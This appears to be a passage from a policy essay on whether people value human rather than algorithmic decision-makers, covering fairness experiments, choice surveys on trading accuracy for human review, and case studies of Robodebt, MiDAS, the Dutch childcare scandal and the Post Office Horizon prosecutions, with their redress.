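Chen and colleagues conclude that people don't regard a hearing before a machine as meaningless. This seems right, but such a hearing may still be worth less to people than one before a human judge. In the first experiment a hearing added 0.5 points for the human judge and 0.1 for the algorithm, and in the second roughly 0.4 and 0.2. The gap between judge and algorithm was not statistically significant in either experiment, though it was in the same direction in both. About a fifth of participants misremembered whether John had had a hearing, which probably made hearings look less valuable than they were.

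The stories described both kinds of judge as highly accurate, but participants still expected more errors from the algorithm. Chen and colleagues estimate that beliefs about accuracy account for 29% of the fairness gap in the bail experiment, and beliefs about how thoroughly the judge considered the facts for another 27%. Beliefs about whether the judge understood John's perspective account for 12%, and beliefs about whether John felt he had a chance to voice his arguments for only 2%. If these estimates are right, much of the gap could disappear as people learn how accurate algorithms are.

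The estimates depend on the strong assumption that no factor the researchers left out affects both how accurate and how fair a participant thinks the procedure is. Someone who dislikes the idea of a robot judge, for example, may give it low marks for both. Hearings clearly made the procedure seem fairer, even though the figure for voice is small. John got a hearing as often before the algorithm as before the human, so differences in voice had little chance to explain the gap between them.

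### How much a person does

Most public bodies that use algorithms keep an official involved. *Fair Governance With Humans and Machines* (Hermstrüwer and Langenbach, 2023) therefore compared four arrangements, ranging from an official deciding alone to an algorithm whose decision nobody can override. In the two middle arrangements, an official sees the algorithm's assessment and then has the final say. In one, the official always analyses the case as well. In the other, the official does so only sometimes and otherwise relies on the algorithm.

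They asked 1,598 Americans to rate one of these arrangements in three settings: sending police to areas at risk of violent crime, admitting pupils to a school, and placing refugees where they are likely to find work. Participants didn't learn how any case turned out. Their average ratings, again from 1 to 7, were:

| Who decides | Policing | School admission | Refugee placement | Overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
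| Official alone | 4.51 | 5.15 | 5.00 | 4.89 |
| Official who always analyses the case too | 5.02 | 5.29 | 5.29 | 5.20 |
| Official who usually relies on the algorithm | 4.74 | 4.86 | 4.94 | 4.84 |
| Algorithm alone | 4.50 | 4.70 | 4.71 | 4.64 |

Overall, people thought it fairest for an official to use the algorithm and still analyse every case, and least fair for the algorithm to decide alone. They rated an official who usually relied on the algorithm about as fair as one who worked without it. But the differences were modest, and even the algorithm alone scored above the middle of the scale.

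In the policing story, people rated the algorithm as highly as a human officer. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach suggest that police violence, including the murder of George Floyd in 2020, had reduced trust in officers. They also describe an experiment in which Black participants preferred traffic cameras to a police officer after seeing a picture that suggested the local force had too few Black officers. In another study, students thought an algorithm would handle university admissions more fairly than a committee. People's opinion of a human decision-maker depends partly on whom they expect to get. Susienka's concession that people who have suffered from biased courts might prefer an AI judge therefore has some support, at least as a claim about preferences.

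Participants also expected the official who used the algorithm and analysed every case to be the most accurate, and this belief explained a considerable part of that arrangement's lead over an official alone. Expected accuracy didn't explain the dislike of full automation, because participants thought the algorithm was about as accurate as the official. The robot-court experiments suggest otherwise, perhaps because they involved a judge ruling on one man's case. Another possible reason is that Hermstrüwer and Langenbach told participants that nobody could override the algorithm, which people may object to even if they don't expect more errors.

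The belief that the combination is most accurate may well be wrong, since Vaccaro and colleagues found that adding a person to an AI that was better than the person alone made the results worse on average. So the arrangement that seems fairest to the public may be the one that critics of mandatory review have most reason to oppose. Participants in Hermstrüwer and Langenbach's study didn't see error rates, so the study doesn't show whether they would still have preferred this arrangement after learning that it caused more wrong decisions.

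The people giving these ratings also had nothing at stake. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach did ask participants what they would want if a decision affected them personally, and the answers hardly differed from what they wanted for everyone else. But imagining a refusal is very different from losing a home. The two researchers cite work in which responses to invented cases closely matched real behaviour, but that work compared survey answers with Swiss votes on whether to grant immigrants citizenship. Because those voters were deciding about others, the comparison is weaker support for using invented cases to predict how a claimant will react to losing her own benefit.

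### Reasons, listeners and appeals

An agency that doesn't want to add officials could try giving better reasons for its decisions. Henning and Langenbach (2024), in *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*, tested this with 4,250 people in Germany. In one story, an Afghan asylum seeker asks to move to a reception centre near his sister. Some participants saw only the decision. Others also read that it followed the applicable regulations, or saw the general criteria for such decisions. The most detailed versions applied the criteria to his case, saying either which facts had led to the decision or what would have had to be different to change it.

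Giving reasons specific to the individual case made both human and automated decisions seem fairer. The effect was larger for automated decisions, and in some cases it effectively closed the gap in perceived fairness. But Henning and Langenbach wrote the reasons themselves rather than taking them from a working system. An agency might get the same approval by giving plausible reasons that don't reflect how its model reached the result.

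A language model can also reply to what a person tells it, which the algorithm in John Smith's case did not do. In *AI Can Help People Feel Heard, but an AI Label Diminishes This Impact* (2024), Yidan Yin, Nan Jia and Cheryl Wakslak had participants describe a difficult situation in their lives. Participants felt more heard when a chatbot replied than when another person did, but labelling a reply as AI-written made them feel less heard. Matan Rubin and colleagues found something similar across nine studies with more than 6,000 people, reported in *Comparing the Value of Perceived Human Versus AI-Generated Empathy* (2025). Participants thought AI-written replies were more empathic and supportive if they believed a person had written them.

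These participants told their own stories, so the experiments are closer to a real hearing than the ones about John Smith. The results suggest that people want another person's attention as well as a suitable reply. This fits Susienka's argument, though it doesn't prove her right about what respect requires. An agency could avoid the problem by hiding that its listener was a machine, but it would then be deceiving people about the thing they care about. The chatbots also had no power over anyone, whereas a claimant may care less about empathy and more about whether the listener can restore her payments.

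In *What's the Appeal?* (2022), Henrietta Lyons and colleagues had people choose between ways of reviewing an algorithm's decision that differed in who conducted the review, how it worked and how long it took. People preferred a human reviewer, a chance to take part and a quick answer, and they rated human review with participation as the fairest.

Participants' reasons included being fully understood, being treated with dignity and having the best chance of a favourable outcome. The last is different from wanting an accurate decision, because both Catherine Taylor and Huq's invented "Elizabeth Taylors", whom the system rightly refused, would want a reviewer likely to say yes. Preferences about appeals therefore can't show which kind of appeal corrects the most errors. But they do give an agency a reason to let people take part in reviews they request, since a reviewer who only rereads the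 file offers them less of what they want.

### Approval for a reviewer who barely looks

*Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, 2026), a collaboration between researchers from the robot-court and policing experiments, tested whether human review closes the fairness gap. Its 7,651 participants considered decisions about bail, sentencing and arbitration. In some versions a human decided, in others an algorithm did, and in the rest a human reviewed what the algorithm had recommended. Human review eliminated the gap, even when the reviewer hardly scrutinised the case. The gap closed fully among White and conservative participants but only partly among Black liberals. *AI, Human, and Hybrid Judges* (Demir, Rose and colleagues, 2026) also found that people rated AI judges as less fair than human ones, but that they saw little difference between human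 judges and a combination of human and AI.

Critics of mandatory review might welcome this result. If people mainly want to know that a person has the final say, an agency could satisfy them with a very light review. Reviewers would rarely change a decision, so they would introduce few errors, and they wouldn't cost much.

They would also correct few errors, and Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues warn of "human-washing". Their participants may have valued the reviewer's authority to step in, or assumed that she would notice anything serious. Public approval doesn't show whether she does, so an agency that looked only at approval ratings would have little reason to give its reviewers more time.

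## Surveys: how much accuracy people would give up for a human decision-maker

The people who rated imaginary judges and officials for fairness gave nothing up by preferring a human. Critics of mandatory review say that human involvement makes decisions less accurate, so it matters whether people would still want a human if they knew it meant more wrong decisions.

### Preference and price

Researchers often ask people about machine decision-makers without telling them how accurate the machines are. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025) reviews a 2018 Pew Research Center survey in which 56% of Americans found automated risk scores unacceptable for people up for parole, and 42% found them acceptable. People who objected may have cared about dignity, or may have assumed the scores were unreliable.

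Some researchers instead tell people that the human and the machine are equally accurate. *Public Perceptions of AI in Medicine and Implications for Future Medical Education* describes an experiment by Chiara Longoni and colleagues in which participants could sign up for a free diagnosis of stress. All participants read the same information about accuracy, but 40% signed up when a clinician would make the diagnosis, compared with 26% when a computer would. This is clear evidence of a preference, but nobody had to give up any accuracy to have a clinician.

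To measure how much accuracy people would give up for a human decision-maker, a survey has to offer them a human who is less accurate than the machine. *Exploring Patient Perspectives, Engagement, and Output Quality* reports a direct question of this kind. Surgical patients chose between a doctor who gave them lower-quality information and an AI that gave them significantly better information without any contact with a doctor. On average they preferred the doctor, even in the groups that had used ChatGPT during their consultation. But the question didn't say how much worse the doctor's information was, so the answers show only that patients would give up some quality, not how much. The patients were also choosing who would explain an operation rather than who would decide their case.

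### How a choice experiment works

Researchers usually use a choice experiment, also called a conjoint experiment, to estimate how much accuracy people would give up for a human decision-maker. Each respondent chooses between two profiles shown side by side, then repeats this with new pairs. A computer sets the features of each profile at random, so the humans in the profiles are no more accurate on average than the machines. If respondents still choose the humans more often, accuracy as stated in the profiles can't be the reason.

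In an invented experiment, 100 people choose who should decide their benefit claims. Every pair contains one human and one algorithm, and each of them wrongly refuses 10%, 20% or 30% of eligible claimants. After many pairs, the results are:

| Feature of the profile | How often respondents choose it |
| --- | --- |
| Human | 60% |
| Algorithm | 40% |
| 10% wrongly refused | 70% |
| 20% wrongly refused | 50% |
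| 30% wrongly refused | 30% |

A human decider raises a profile's chance of being chosen by 20 percentage points, and each extra point of error lowers it by 2. The exchange rate is therefore

effect of a human ÷ effect of one point of error = 20 ÷ 2 = 10

The 10 percentage points of error that a human seems to be worth may not be the value any respondent places on one. The results in the table would be exactly the same if 40 of the 100 respondents always chose the human and the other 60 chose whichever profile had fewer errors, picking the algorithm if there was a tie. In that case, 40 people would accept any error rate on offer to get a human, and 60 would accept no extra errors at all. Most respondents would also prefer the algorithm when accuracy was equal, even though the human wins 60% of the choices.

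Real samples are less extreme, but any exchange rate calculated from averages may still describe very few of the participants.

### What job seekers chose

Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026), in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, asked 1,919 Americans who were looking for work to choose between hiring systems that might evaluate them. Each person made eight choices. The systems differed in who decided, in how many qualified applicants they wrongly rejected, and in four other features. The effects on a system's chance of being chosen were:

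| Change to the system | Effect in percentage points |
| --- | --- |
| Wrongful rejections fall from 30% to 10% | 28.5 |
| A human decides, with AI advice or after AI screening | 27.2 |
| Rejected applicants can ask a human to look again | 15.6 |
| Applicants can ask for a human from the start | 12.9 |
| Applicants get a meaningful explanation | 12.8 |
| Someone independent audits the system for bias | 6.8 |

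By the method above, human involvement was worth about 19 percentage points of wrongful rejections. That is a large added risk for an applicant, nearly tripling a 10% chance of being wrongly turned down. Wang and colleagues warn against reading their effects as rates at which people would trade one feature for another, or as the preferences of a majority.

They also tested why people want these features. The value of an appeal barely changed when the system wrongly rejected 30% of qualified people rather than 10%, although it should have about tripled if applicants wanted appeals only to correct mistakes. The results were precise enough to rule out a change of more than 3 percentage points, about a fifth of what the appeal was worth. The value of a human decider didn't rise with the error rate either. Job seekers slightly preferred a human who saw every application to one who saw only those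 that had passed the AI's screening. Only the first human could rescue someone the AI would have rejected, yet this preference didn't grow as errors became more common.

We would expect this result if people see an appeal as a process value, but there are other explanations. Wang and colleagues suggest that applicants may doubt that appeals work in a system that makes many mistakes. Respondents may also have simply counted the attractive features in each column. Judging by their pay, they spent about five minutes on the whole survey, which left little time to think about how an appeal and an error rate interact. The experiment is good evidence that people don't choose procedures by calculating how many errors each would correct, but weaker evidence that they want respect.

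The bias audit came last, which is a difficulty for Huq's proposed right to a well-calibrated machine, because that right depends on auditors. Applicants seem to want something they can use themselves. But appeals and audits involved no expense or delay in the experiment, and a real applicant might feel differently about an appeal that took three months.

### Judges, lenders and doctors

Bansak and Paulson (2024), in *Public attitudes on performance for algorithmic and human decision-makers*, surveyed about 9,000 Americans. Some chose between decision-makers for bail and others between decision-makers for bank loans. For bail, each decision-maker's profile gave the rate of crime by defendants released by mistake and the rates at which the decision-maker wrongly jailed white and minority defendants. For loans, it gave the default rate and the rates at which the decision-maker wrongly refused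 white and minority applicants.

When one profile was human and the other an algorithm, respondents chose the human 7.6 percentage points more often for bail and 4.3 points more often for loans. For bail, an algorithm needed a crime rate 8 points lower than the human's to be chosen as often. For loans, the paper's regression results imply that a default rate roughly one point lower would be enough.

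Respondents' beliefs about the real world explain a good deal of this preference. About 40% of those comparing a human with an algorithm for bail thought that humans are both fairer and better at keeping crime down, and they chose the human 63% of the time. Another 33% thought algorithms are better on both counts, and they chose the algorithm 56% of the time. The profiles stated how well each decision-maker performed, but people seem to have partly relied on what they already believed. Someone who distrusts the figures and chooses the human may think that the human makes fewer errors, and so not see herself as giving up any accuracy.

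In medicine, better AI performance can apparently make up for the lack of a human. *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence* reports a choice experiment in which a clinician's presence raised the chance that respondents chose a medical visit by 18.4 percentage points. Learning that the AI performed as well as a general practitioner had almost the same effect, and learning that it outperformed specialists raised the chance by 32.5 points.

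These estimates differ too much to give a single figure for how much accuracy people would give up for human involvement. A wrongful rejection and a loan default are different kinds of error, and respondents probably also judge a number against the other numbers they see. Wang and colleagues showed error rates of 10%, 20% and 30%, which make a difference of one or two percentage points look trivial. But an agency may have to decide about a difference that small. In the worked example of the critics' argument, mandatory review raised the error rate from 4% to 6%. The hiring and bail estimates suggest that the average respondent would accept this increase, but the hiring experiment didn't test a difference that small.

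### When more is at stake

In *Governing algorithmic decisions* (2022), Waldman and Martin measured how legitimate people found decisions rather than what they would choose. They recruited 294 people online, who each read 30 short descriptions of a public body using a computer program to make decisions. Respondents rated how far they agreed that the decision was legitimate on a slider scored from −100 to 100. Another 305 people rated decisions made by humans.

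Some descriptions said that the organisation had hired a professional to oversee the program's decision, and others said only that it had told citizens about the program. Oversight added 11.1 points to the score, while each additional 10 percentage points of error took away 10.8. Oversight therefore made up for about 10 percentage points of error on average, but this varied greatly with the decision. The last column below comes from dividing the gain by the loss:

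| Decision | Gain from oversight | Loss per 10 points of error | Error that oversight makes up for |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Which potholes to fix | 2.3 | 12.1 | 2 points |
| Which schools get funds | 8.7 | 10.1 | 9 points |
| Which health services a patient gets | 12.7 | 10.3 | 12 points |
| Which neighbourhoods police patrol | 16.8 | 10.5 | 16 points |
| Who gets parole | 19.0 | 11.1 | 17 points |

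Oversight helped more with important decisions, though Waldman and Martin had expected it to help less. This fits Susienka's view that a person should take responsibility when a decision will shape someone's life. However, the descriptions didn't say that the professional looked at each case or could change the result, so people gave a lot of credit for very little review, as they did with the reviewer who barely looks.

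Respondents also gave programs with oversight a higher average rating (8.9) than human decisions (−8.7), so they weren't simply in favour of humans. In *Are Algorithmic Decisions Legitimate?*, a companion study of companies, Martin and Waldman (2022) found that notices and impact statements generally didn't make algorithmic decisions seem more legitimate.

High stakes can also make people care more about accuracy. Nussberger, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence*, ran seven studies with 2,475 people in the United States and Britain. Respondents rated interpretability, meaning whether people can understand how an AI reaches its decisions, as more than moderately important, and as more important when the stakes were high. Then 112 people placed a slider between an AI that was completely accurate but impossible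 to explain and one that was completely explainable but not at all accurate. On average they leaned towards accuracy, and leaned further when the stakes were high. In a larger study, 1,344 people also leaned towards accuracy, but the stakes made very little difference.

So people may call something important and still give it up when keeping it would reduce accuracy. Bansak and Paulson found the same with fairness between racial groups. When asked directly about bail, 26% of respondents called this fairness their top priority, while 20% named a low rate of wrongful detention. But in their choices, closing a gap of 20 percentage points between the groups' rates of wrongful detention counted for only as much as lowering both rates by 3 points. *Public perception of accuracy-fairness trade-offs in algorithmic decisions in the United States* (Mourali, Novakowski and colleagues, 2025) also found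 that support for algorithms with more equal results fell sharply as they became less accurate than the alternative.

People in the hiring experiment were less willing to give up human involvement for accuracy than Nussberger and colleagues' respondents were to give up explanations. But the designs are too different to show that people value a human more than an explanation. Nussberger and colleagues made respondents choose between extremes, and their instructions defined accuracy as making fewer mistakes, which they admit may have made it more attractive. An accurate AI doesn't have to be completely inexplicable, so an agency can't infer from their results that the public would excuse it from giving reasons.

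### Aversion and appreciation

Research is mixed on whether people like or dislike relying on algorithms. In the nine studies in *People are averse to machines making moral decisions* (Bigman and Gray, 2018), participants objected to machines making moral decisions in driving, law, medicine and war, largely because they thought machines can't fully think or feel. They objected even when the decisions turned out well. Bigman and Gray tried three remedies, including limiting the machine to giving advice. Some showed promise, but the aversion was difficult to eliminate.

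Kennedy, Waggoner and Ward (2018), in *Trust in Public Policy Algorithms*, found that people placed considerable trust in algorithms compared with other sources of advice on political events and on whether offenders would commit new crimes, even when told that humans were just as good. In a choice experiment on what makes such an algorithm attractive, several features that worry scholars mattered little to the public.

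Both findings can be right. Solove and Matsumi argue that a forecast of reoffending doesn't determine what to do with the offender, so someone can trust a program to make the forecast and still want a person to make the decision. *Liability Sharing and Staffing in AI-Assisted Online Medical Consultation* (2026) cites 2019 work by Noah Castelo and colleagues, who found that people resist algorithms more when a task seems subjective and in need of human insight. Raviv (2025), in *When do Citizens Resist Using AI Algorithms in Public Policy?*, found that Americans accept algorithms more readily in decisions meant to help people than in those meant to penalise them.

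People's experience with a particular algorithm can also change their minds. Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues showed in 2015 that people avoid an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even when it clearly outperforms human judgement. They called this algorithm aversion. In 2019 Jennifer Logg and colleagues described the opposite, algorithm appreciation, in which people prefer an algorithm's advice to a person's. According to *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025), aversion is often stronger among experts in the relevant field.

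But Waldman and Martin's respondents penalized human error more. Each additional 10 percentage points of error lowered the legitimacy of a human decision by 14.8 points and that of an algorithmic decision by 10.8. Perhaps the results differ because these respondents read a statistic, while Dietvorst's participants watched the algorithm make mistakes. If so, people who support an accurate system in a survey might stop supporting it once newspapers begin reporting its mistakes, even if it makes no more of them than respondents were told to expect.

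People's role in the decision also matters. Dietvorst and Logg studied people who were deciding whether to use an algorithm's advice and could often ignore it. Bansak and Paulson's respondents were choosing a decision-maker for other people, and Wang's were imagining themselves as applicants. A caseworker may dislike a program because it threatens her judgement, but we can infer little from that about whether claimants want her to override it.

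### People who expect less from officials

People who expect an official to be biased against them have less reason to give up accuracy for a human decision-maker. For example, in an experiment by Susan Miller and Lael Keiser, Black participants preferred traffic cameras to police officers. In a 2024 study by Kim and Peng, which *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* summarises, Americans were generally averse to AI judges, but racial and ethnic minorities approved of them more than the majority did.

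These respondents may expect the machine to be more accurate and to treat them with more dignity, so choosing it needn't mean giving up one for the other. Arnold and colleagues' findings about bail in New York City give their distrust of officials some basis. Gaozhao, Wright and Gainey's *Bureaucrat or Artificial Intelligence*, a choice experiment on public services, varied the race of the official and found a preference for minority officials. When researchers offer only "a human", each respondent has to imagine who that is.

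But people who distrust officials may also distrust machines. For example, adding a human reviewer to an algorithm only partly closed the fairness gap among Black liberals. Someone who thinks courts are biased may expect a program trained on court records to have the same bias.

Preferences also differed by party in Bansak and Paulson's bail experiment, where Republicans chose the human 12.7 percentage points more often than the algorithm and Democrats only 4.5 points more often. People therefore vary widely around the average in how strongly they prefer human judges, and a rule requiring a human for everyone would also apply to people who would rather not have one.

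### What a preference can justify

Many of Hermstrüwer and Langenbach's participants seemed to want human review because they thought it prevents errors. Evidence about errors could change the minds of people who want it for that reason. An agency that cites public support for human review should therefore first tell people how review affects its error rate. Any remaining support would be a better measure of how much people value being judged by a person.

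Familiarity might make people more accepting of machines. In *Multinational Attitudes Toward AI in Health Care and Diagnostics Among Hospital Patients*, 79.7% of patients who called themselves AI experts liked the idea of hospitals using AI to assist diagnosis, compared with 46.2% of those who knew nothing about AI. But people who like AI may be the ones who choose to learn about it. *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (2025) compared two waves of a survey about AI making decisions and found that acceptance was lower after generative AI spread. So it is far from certain that the wish for human deciders will fade, as Huq guesses.

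Even a stable, well-informed preference for a decision-maker would not show that it has the right to decide. People may also go along with a system without thinking it legitimate. Among Wang's job seekers, 7.8% doubted that AI hiring was legitimate but would still apply to employers that used it, perhaps because they needed a job.

People's preferences carry most weight when they bear the consequences themselves. A benefits claimant might ask for human review knowing that it makes a wrong refusal more likely, but her choice does not justify imposing review on another claimant who wants the lower risk. In the invented experiment, a right to ask for a human would suit both the 40 people who always choose one and the 60 who want the fewest errors, whereas a rule based on the average amount of accuracy people were willing to give up would suit only one group.

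A community has to choose one rule for bail, where strangers bear some of the risk. Bansak and Paulson recount that California voters in 2020 rejected a plan to replace cash bail with algorithmic risk assessments, after a campaign costing about $10 million portrayed the assessments as discriminatory. The vote had a democratic authority that no survey has. But the alternative was cash bail, so the result doesn't show how much extra crime or needless detention Californians would accept to have a judge decide.

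## Case reports: who answered when decision systems failed

People often want a human to decide because they expect someone to answer for a wrong decision. Inquiries and lawsuits have recorded what happened after four large failures: Australia's Robodebt scheme, Michigan's MiDAS system, the Dutch childcare benefits scandal and the British Post Office's Horizon prosecutions. In each, a public body wrongly accused a great many people of owing money, committing fraud or stealing.

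We know about these four cases because they went wrong. Nobody holds an inquiry into an automated system that works, or into a faulty one whose errors caseworkers regularly correct. The cases can therefore show how a safeguard breaks down, but not how often. They are also a poor test of the critics' argument against mandatory review, which concerns systems that make fewer errors than people.

### Robodebt

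Australian welfare recipients reported their earnings every fortnight, and their payments depended on what they had earned in that fortnight. From about July 2015, the Department of Human Services checked these reports against records from the tax office. The Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026) describes how the check worked. The department spread a person's taxed income evenly over the period it covered, which for a full year means

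assumed fortnightly income = annual income ÷ 26

Suppose a student earns A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other half. The formula spreads her annual income of A$13,000 evenly over 26 fortnights, at A$500 each. She therefore appears to have hidden A$6,500 during the 13 fortnights in which she truthfully reported earning nothing.

The department then asked the person to explain the difference. If they didn't send enough information, it recorded a debt, which it could collect from their later benefits, tax refund or bank account. The social policy scholar Peter Whiteford pointed out in *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, published in The Conversation, that many people on benefits don't have steady earnings all year. Students are especially unlikely to have them, because the academic year and the tax year don't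 coincide.

The law also required the department to use what people had actually earned each fortnight. By relying on averages, the government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million of it from 381,000 of them.

Before Robodebt, staff who noticed a difference normally asked the employer for pay records. Under the scheme, recipients had to find the records themselves, sometimes for jobs as far back as 2010. Removing the staff's check caused much of the harm, since anyone who looked at the student's payslips would have seen when she stopped working. But an official who averaged her income by hand, as the policy allowed, would have recorded the same false debt.

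### MiDAS

The Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, decided whether people qualified for unemployment benefits and whether they had obtained them by fraud. Bridge Michigan reports that the state designed it to work without human oversight. In *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019), a federal appeals court summarised allegations by some of the accused that MiDAS sent them a questionnaire and found them guilty of fraud if they didn't reply within ten days. They also alleged that it spread workers' earnings over weeks they hadn't worked, much as Robodebt did. The penalty could be four times the supposed overpayment.

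State auditors found that in 2014 Michigan's unemployment agency hadn't given people proper notice of fraud accusations, so many learned of them too late to appeal, according to Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017). Those who did appeal joined a queue that reached more than 26,000 cases in April 2015, as FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016) reports. A lawyer complained to the station that people took time off work for hearings and then found that their cases had been dismissed.

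The agency reviewed the cases of more than 62,000 people who had received a fraud penalty and never appealed. WKAR's *Michigan Reverses 70 Percent of Fraud Cases, To Refund $21M* (2017) reports that the agency reversed about 44,000 of these cases. A reversal means that the agency withdrew the accusation of fraud, though some of these people may still have been overpaid by mistake. This review gives a better estimate of the system's error rate than the 92% often cited in news reports, which is based on appeals that upheld only 8% of the fraud findings. People who appealed probably had stronger cases than those who didn't.

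These totals closely match Huq's figures for MiDAS, in which the system was wrong about twice as often when it acted alone as when staff were involved. The review also shows that a low number of appeals is poor evidence that errors are rare, since most of the people in it had been wrongly accused and none had appealed.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Dutch parents received childcare benefit in advance and might later have to prove that they had been entitled to it. From 2013, the tax administration scored applications for risk using a model trained on past cases. Amnesty International (2021), in *Xenophobic Machines*, reports that the model gave people without Dutch nationality higher scores. An official examined the highest-scoring applications but had no information about why they had scored high. The Dutch data protection authority later found that the use of nationality was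 unlawful and discriminatory.

Here a person did look at the cases that the model flagged, and people had also made the policy harsh. If a parent couldn't account for part of her childcare costs, officials could reclaim the whole year's benefit, so a small gap in the paperwork could leave a family owing tens of thousands of euros. Officials also labelled many parents as deliberate or grossly negligent offenders and refused to let them repay in manageable instalments.

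The risk model played no part in what happened to some victims. In 2014, investigators who suspected a childminding agency in Eindhoven stopped the benefits of about 300 families who used it, without first establishing whether each family had done anything wrong. Officials treated these parents as a group, which is what defenders of individual judgement fear machines will do.

### The Post Office and Horizon

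Subpostmasters, who ran most British post office branches as independent business people, had to use Fujitsu's accounting software, Horizon, which calculated how much money a branch should have. When a software error made this figure too high, money seemed to be missing, and the Post Office told the subpostmaster to make up the difference.

In the Horizon cases, Post Office investigators interviewed subpostmasters suspected of theft, lawyers decided whether to charge them, and courts convicted them, so strictly speaking no decision was automated. The Post Office brought most of the cases in England and Wales itself, so the organisation claiming the money also employed the investigators and instructed the prosecutors. Courts presumed that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence that it wasn't, and subpostmasters had little access to the records that might have provided such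 evidence.

Jo Hamilton, who ran a Post Office branch in Hampshire, appeared to be about £36,000 short. According to the Court of Appeal's judgment in *Hamilton v Post Office* (2021), the investigator wrote that he could find no evidence of theft. The Post Office charged her with theft anyway, and dropped the charge when she admitted false accounting.

Sir Wyn Williams, a retired judge, published the first volume of his public inquiry's report in July 2025. City AM's *Post Office and Fujitsu chiefs 'maintained fiction' on faulty Horizon system* summarises his findings. About 1,000 people were prosecuted, and only 50 to 60 escaped conviction. Some 236 went to prison. Fujitsu employees knew the Horizon software had bugs, and Post Office officials should have known. The report also connects the scandal with 13 suicides.

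### Who could have stopped it

In late 2014, before Robodebt began, lawyers at Australia's Department of Social Services warned that the scheme's use of income averaging might not comply with the law. In February 2015, officials told two ministers that the law would have to change. But by 3 March, the proposal for the Cabinet stated that no new law was needed and did not mention averaging. The Cabinet approved the scheme, expecting the wider package of measures to save A$1.7 billion over five years.

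People could get their debts overturned by appealing to an independent tribunal. Tribunal members repeatedly rejected income averaging, which is good evidence that a human reviewer can correct an automated error. The department accepted these individual losses but kept averaging everyone else's income. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* adds that several inquiries by oversight bodies also failed to stop it. The government did not stop relying solely on averages until November 2019, the same month victims filed a class action.

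The Dutch tax administration had a similar warning. In 2017 one of its own lawyers, Sandra Palmen, advised that it had treated the Eindhoven parents unlawfully and should compensate them, but her superiors set the advice aside. The national ombudsman recommended compensation the same year. Parents could also go to court, where judges examined individual cases and could reverse the decisions. But until October 2019 the highest administrative court, part of the Council of State, accepted that the law required officials to reclaim the full amount, so parents had human review by judges who did not question the rule.

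In Britain, by contrast, the problem was unreliable evidence rather than an unfair benefits rule. The courts had to decide whether somebody had stolen money or falsified accounts. The Court of Appeal found in 2021 that the Post Office had failed to investigate problems with Horizon properly or disclose what it knew about them. A judge or jury can't correct an error if the prosecutor withholds the facts that would reveal it.

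Adding people seems the most obvious remedy in Michigan's case, but it did nothing for those MiDAS had already accused. The state unemployment agency announced in autumn 2015 that employees would start checking the system's findings, according to FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016). The agency didn't announce the results of its review of the earlier cases until August 2017.

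### Redress by 2026

Robodebt's victims received about A$112 million in a first settlement. The Royal Commission, a public inquiry held in 2022 and 2023, then uncovered documents suggesting that officials had known the scheme was unlawful or hadn't cared whether it was. Two victims challenged the settlement because of this evidence, and in June 2026 the Federal Court approved a new settlement worth up to another A$548.5 million. Of this, A$475 million is for compensation, before a litigation funder's commission and some smaller payments are deducted, and the rest is for legal and administrative costs. The New Daily's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* (2026) reports about 125,000 registered claimants and a total cost to the government of more than A$2.4 billion for the scheme.

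Most victims who repaid money towards a false debt can either take a fixed A$1,750 without proving anything or submit evidence for an individual assessment, which may pay much more. The court expected all the fixed payments to go out by February 2027, but the individual ones not until the end of July 2028. A victim who wants a person to consider what the debt did to her life may therefore have to wait about 17 months longer.

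In Michigan, the 2017 review led to US$20.8 million in refunds. Victims also sought damages through a class action that began in 2015, led by Grant Bauserman, whose tax refund the agency had taken because of a fraud finding it later withdrew. The agency argued that the claimants had sued too late, but the Michigan Supreme Court rejected that argument in 2019. In 2022, seven years after the suit began, the court ruled in *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency* that people could seek damages from the state for violations of their constitutional right to due process. A few months later, the state agreed to pay US$20 million.

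The Dutch government promised at least €30,000 to each parent it recognised as a victim. By 2025 it had recognised roughly 40,000, but many were still waiting for a decision on losses above that amount. Officials had to examine each family's history to value a lost home or career, and they had far too few people to do it quickly.

The Post Office's victims have received the most money. The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *New action on redress for postmasters affected by Post Office scandals* reports that about £1,731 million had been paid to more than 14,000 claimants by 30 September 2026, with 87% of claims settled. Earlier, more than 500 subpostmasters had sued the Post Office and won a £58 million settlement, but most of it went on legal fees. Parliament quashed many of the convictions by a special law in 2024, after a television drama made the scandal famous.

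Even the redress for Post Office victims was hard to contest. The Justice Gap's *1,500 Post Office victims await compensation from 're-traumatising' redress system* (2026) reports a parliamentary committee's findings that fixed-sum offers took 143 days on average, against a target of 30, and that the lack of an independent appeal risked further injustice. The government has since announced independent reviews for people whose claims for a fixed sum it rejected for lack of evidence, and for people who accepted a fixed sum but think their claim was undervalued.

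### Consequences for those in charge

Taxpayers have paid for most of this redress. According to the same committee, Fujitsu had acknowledged a moral obligation to contribute to the Horizon payments but hadn't yet paid anything towards the bill of about £2 billion.

The new Robodebt claim accused five senior officials, including the head of the Department of Human Services and its chief lawyer, of misfeasance in public office, which roughly means knowingly or recklessly abusing official power. The claim was against the government as their employer, and the parties settled, so no court decided whether the officials had committed misfeasance. The Australian Public Service Commission separately found in 2024 that 12 current and former public servants had broken the code of conduct a total of 97 times. The Mansfield Courier reported that in 2025 an anti-corruption commission was investigating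 six people whom the Royal Commission had referred to it.

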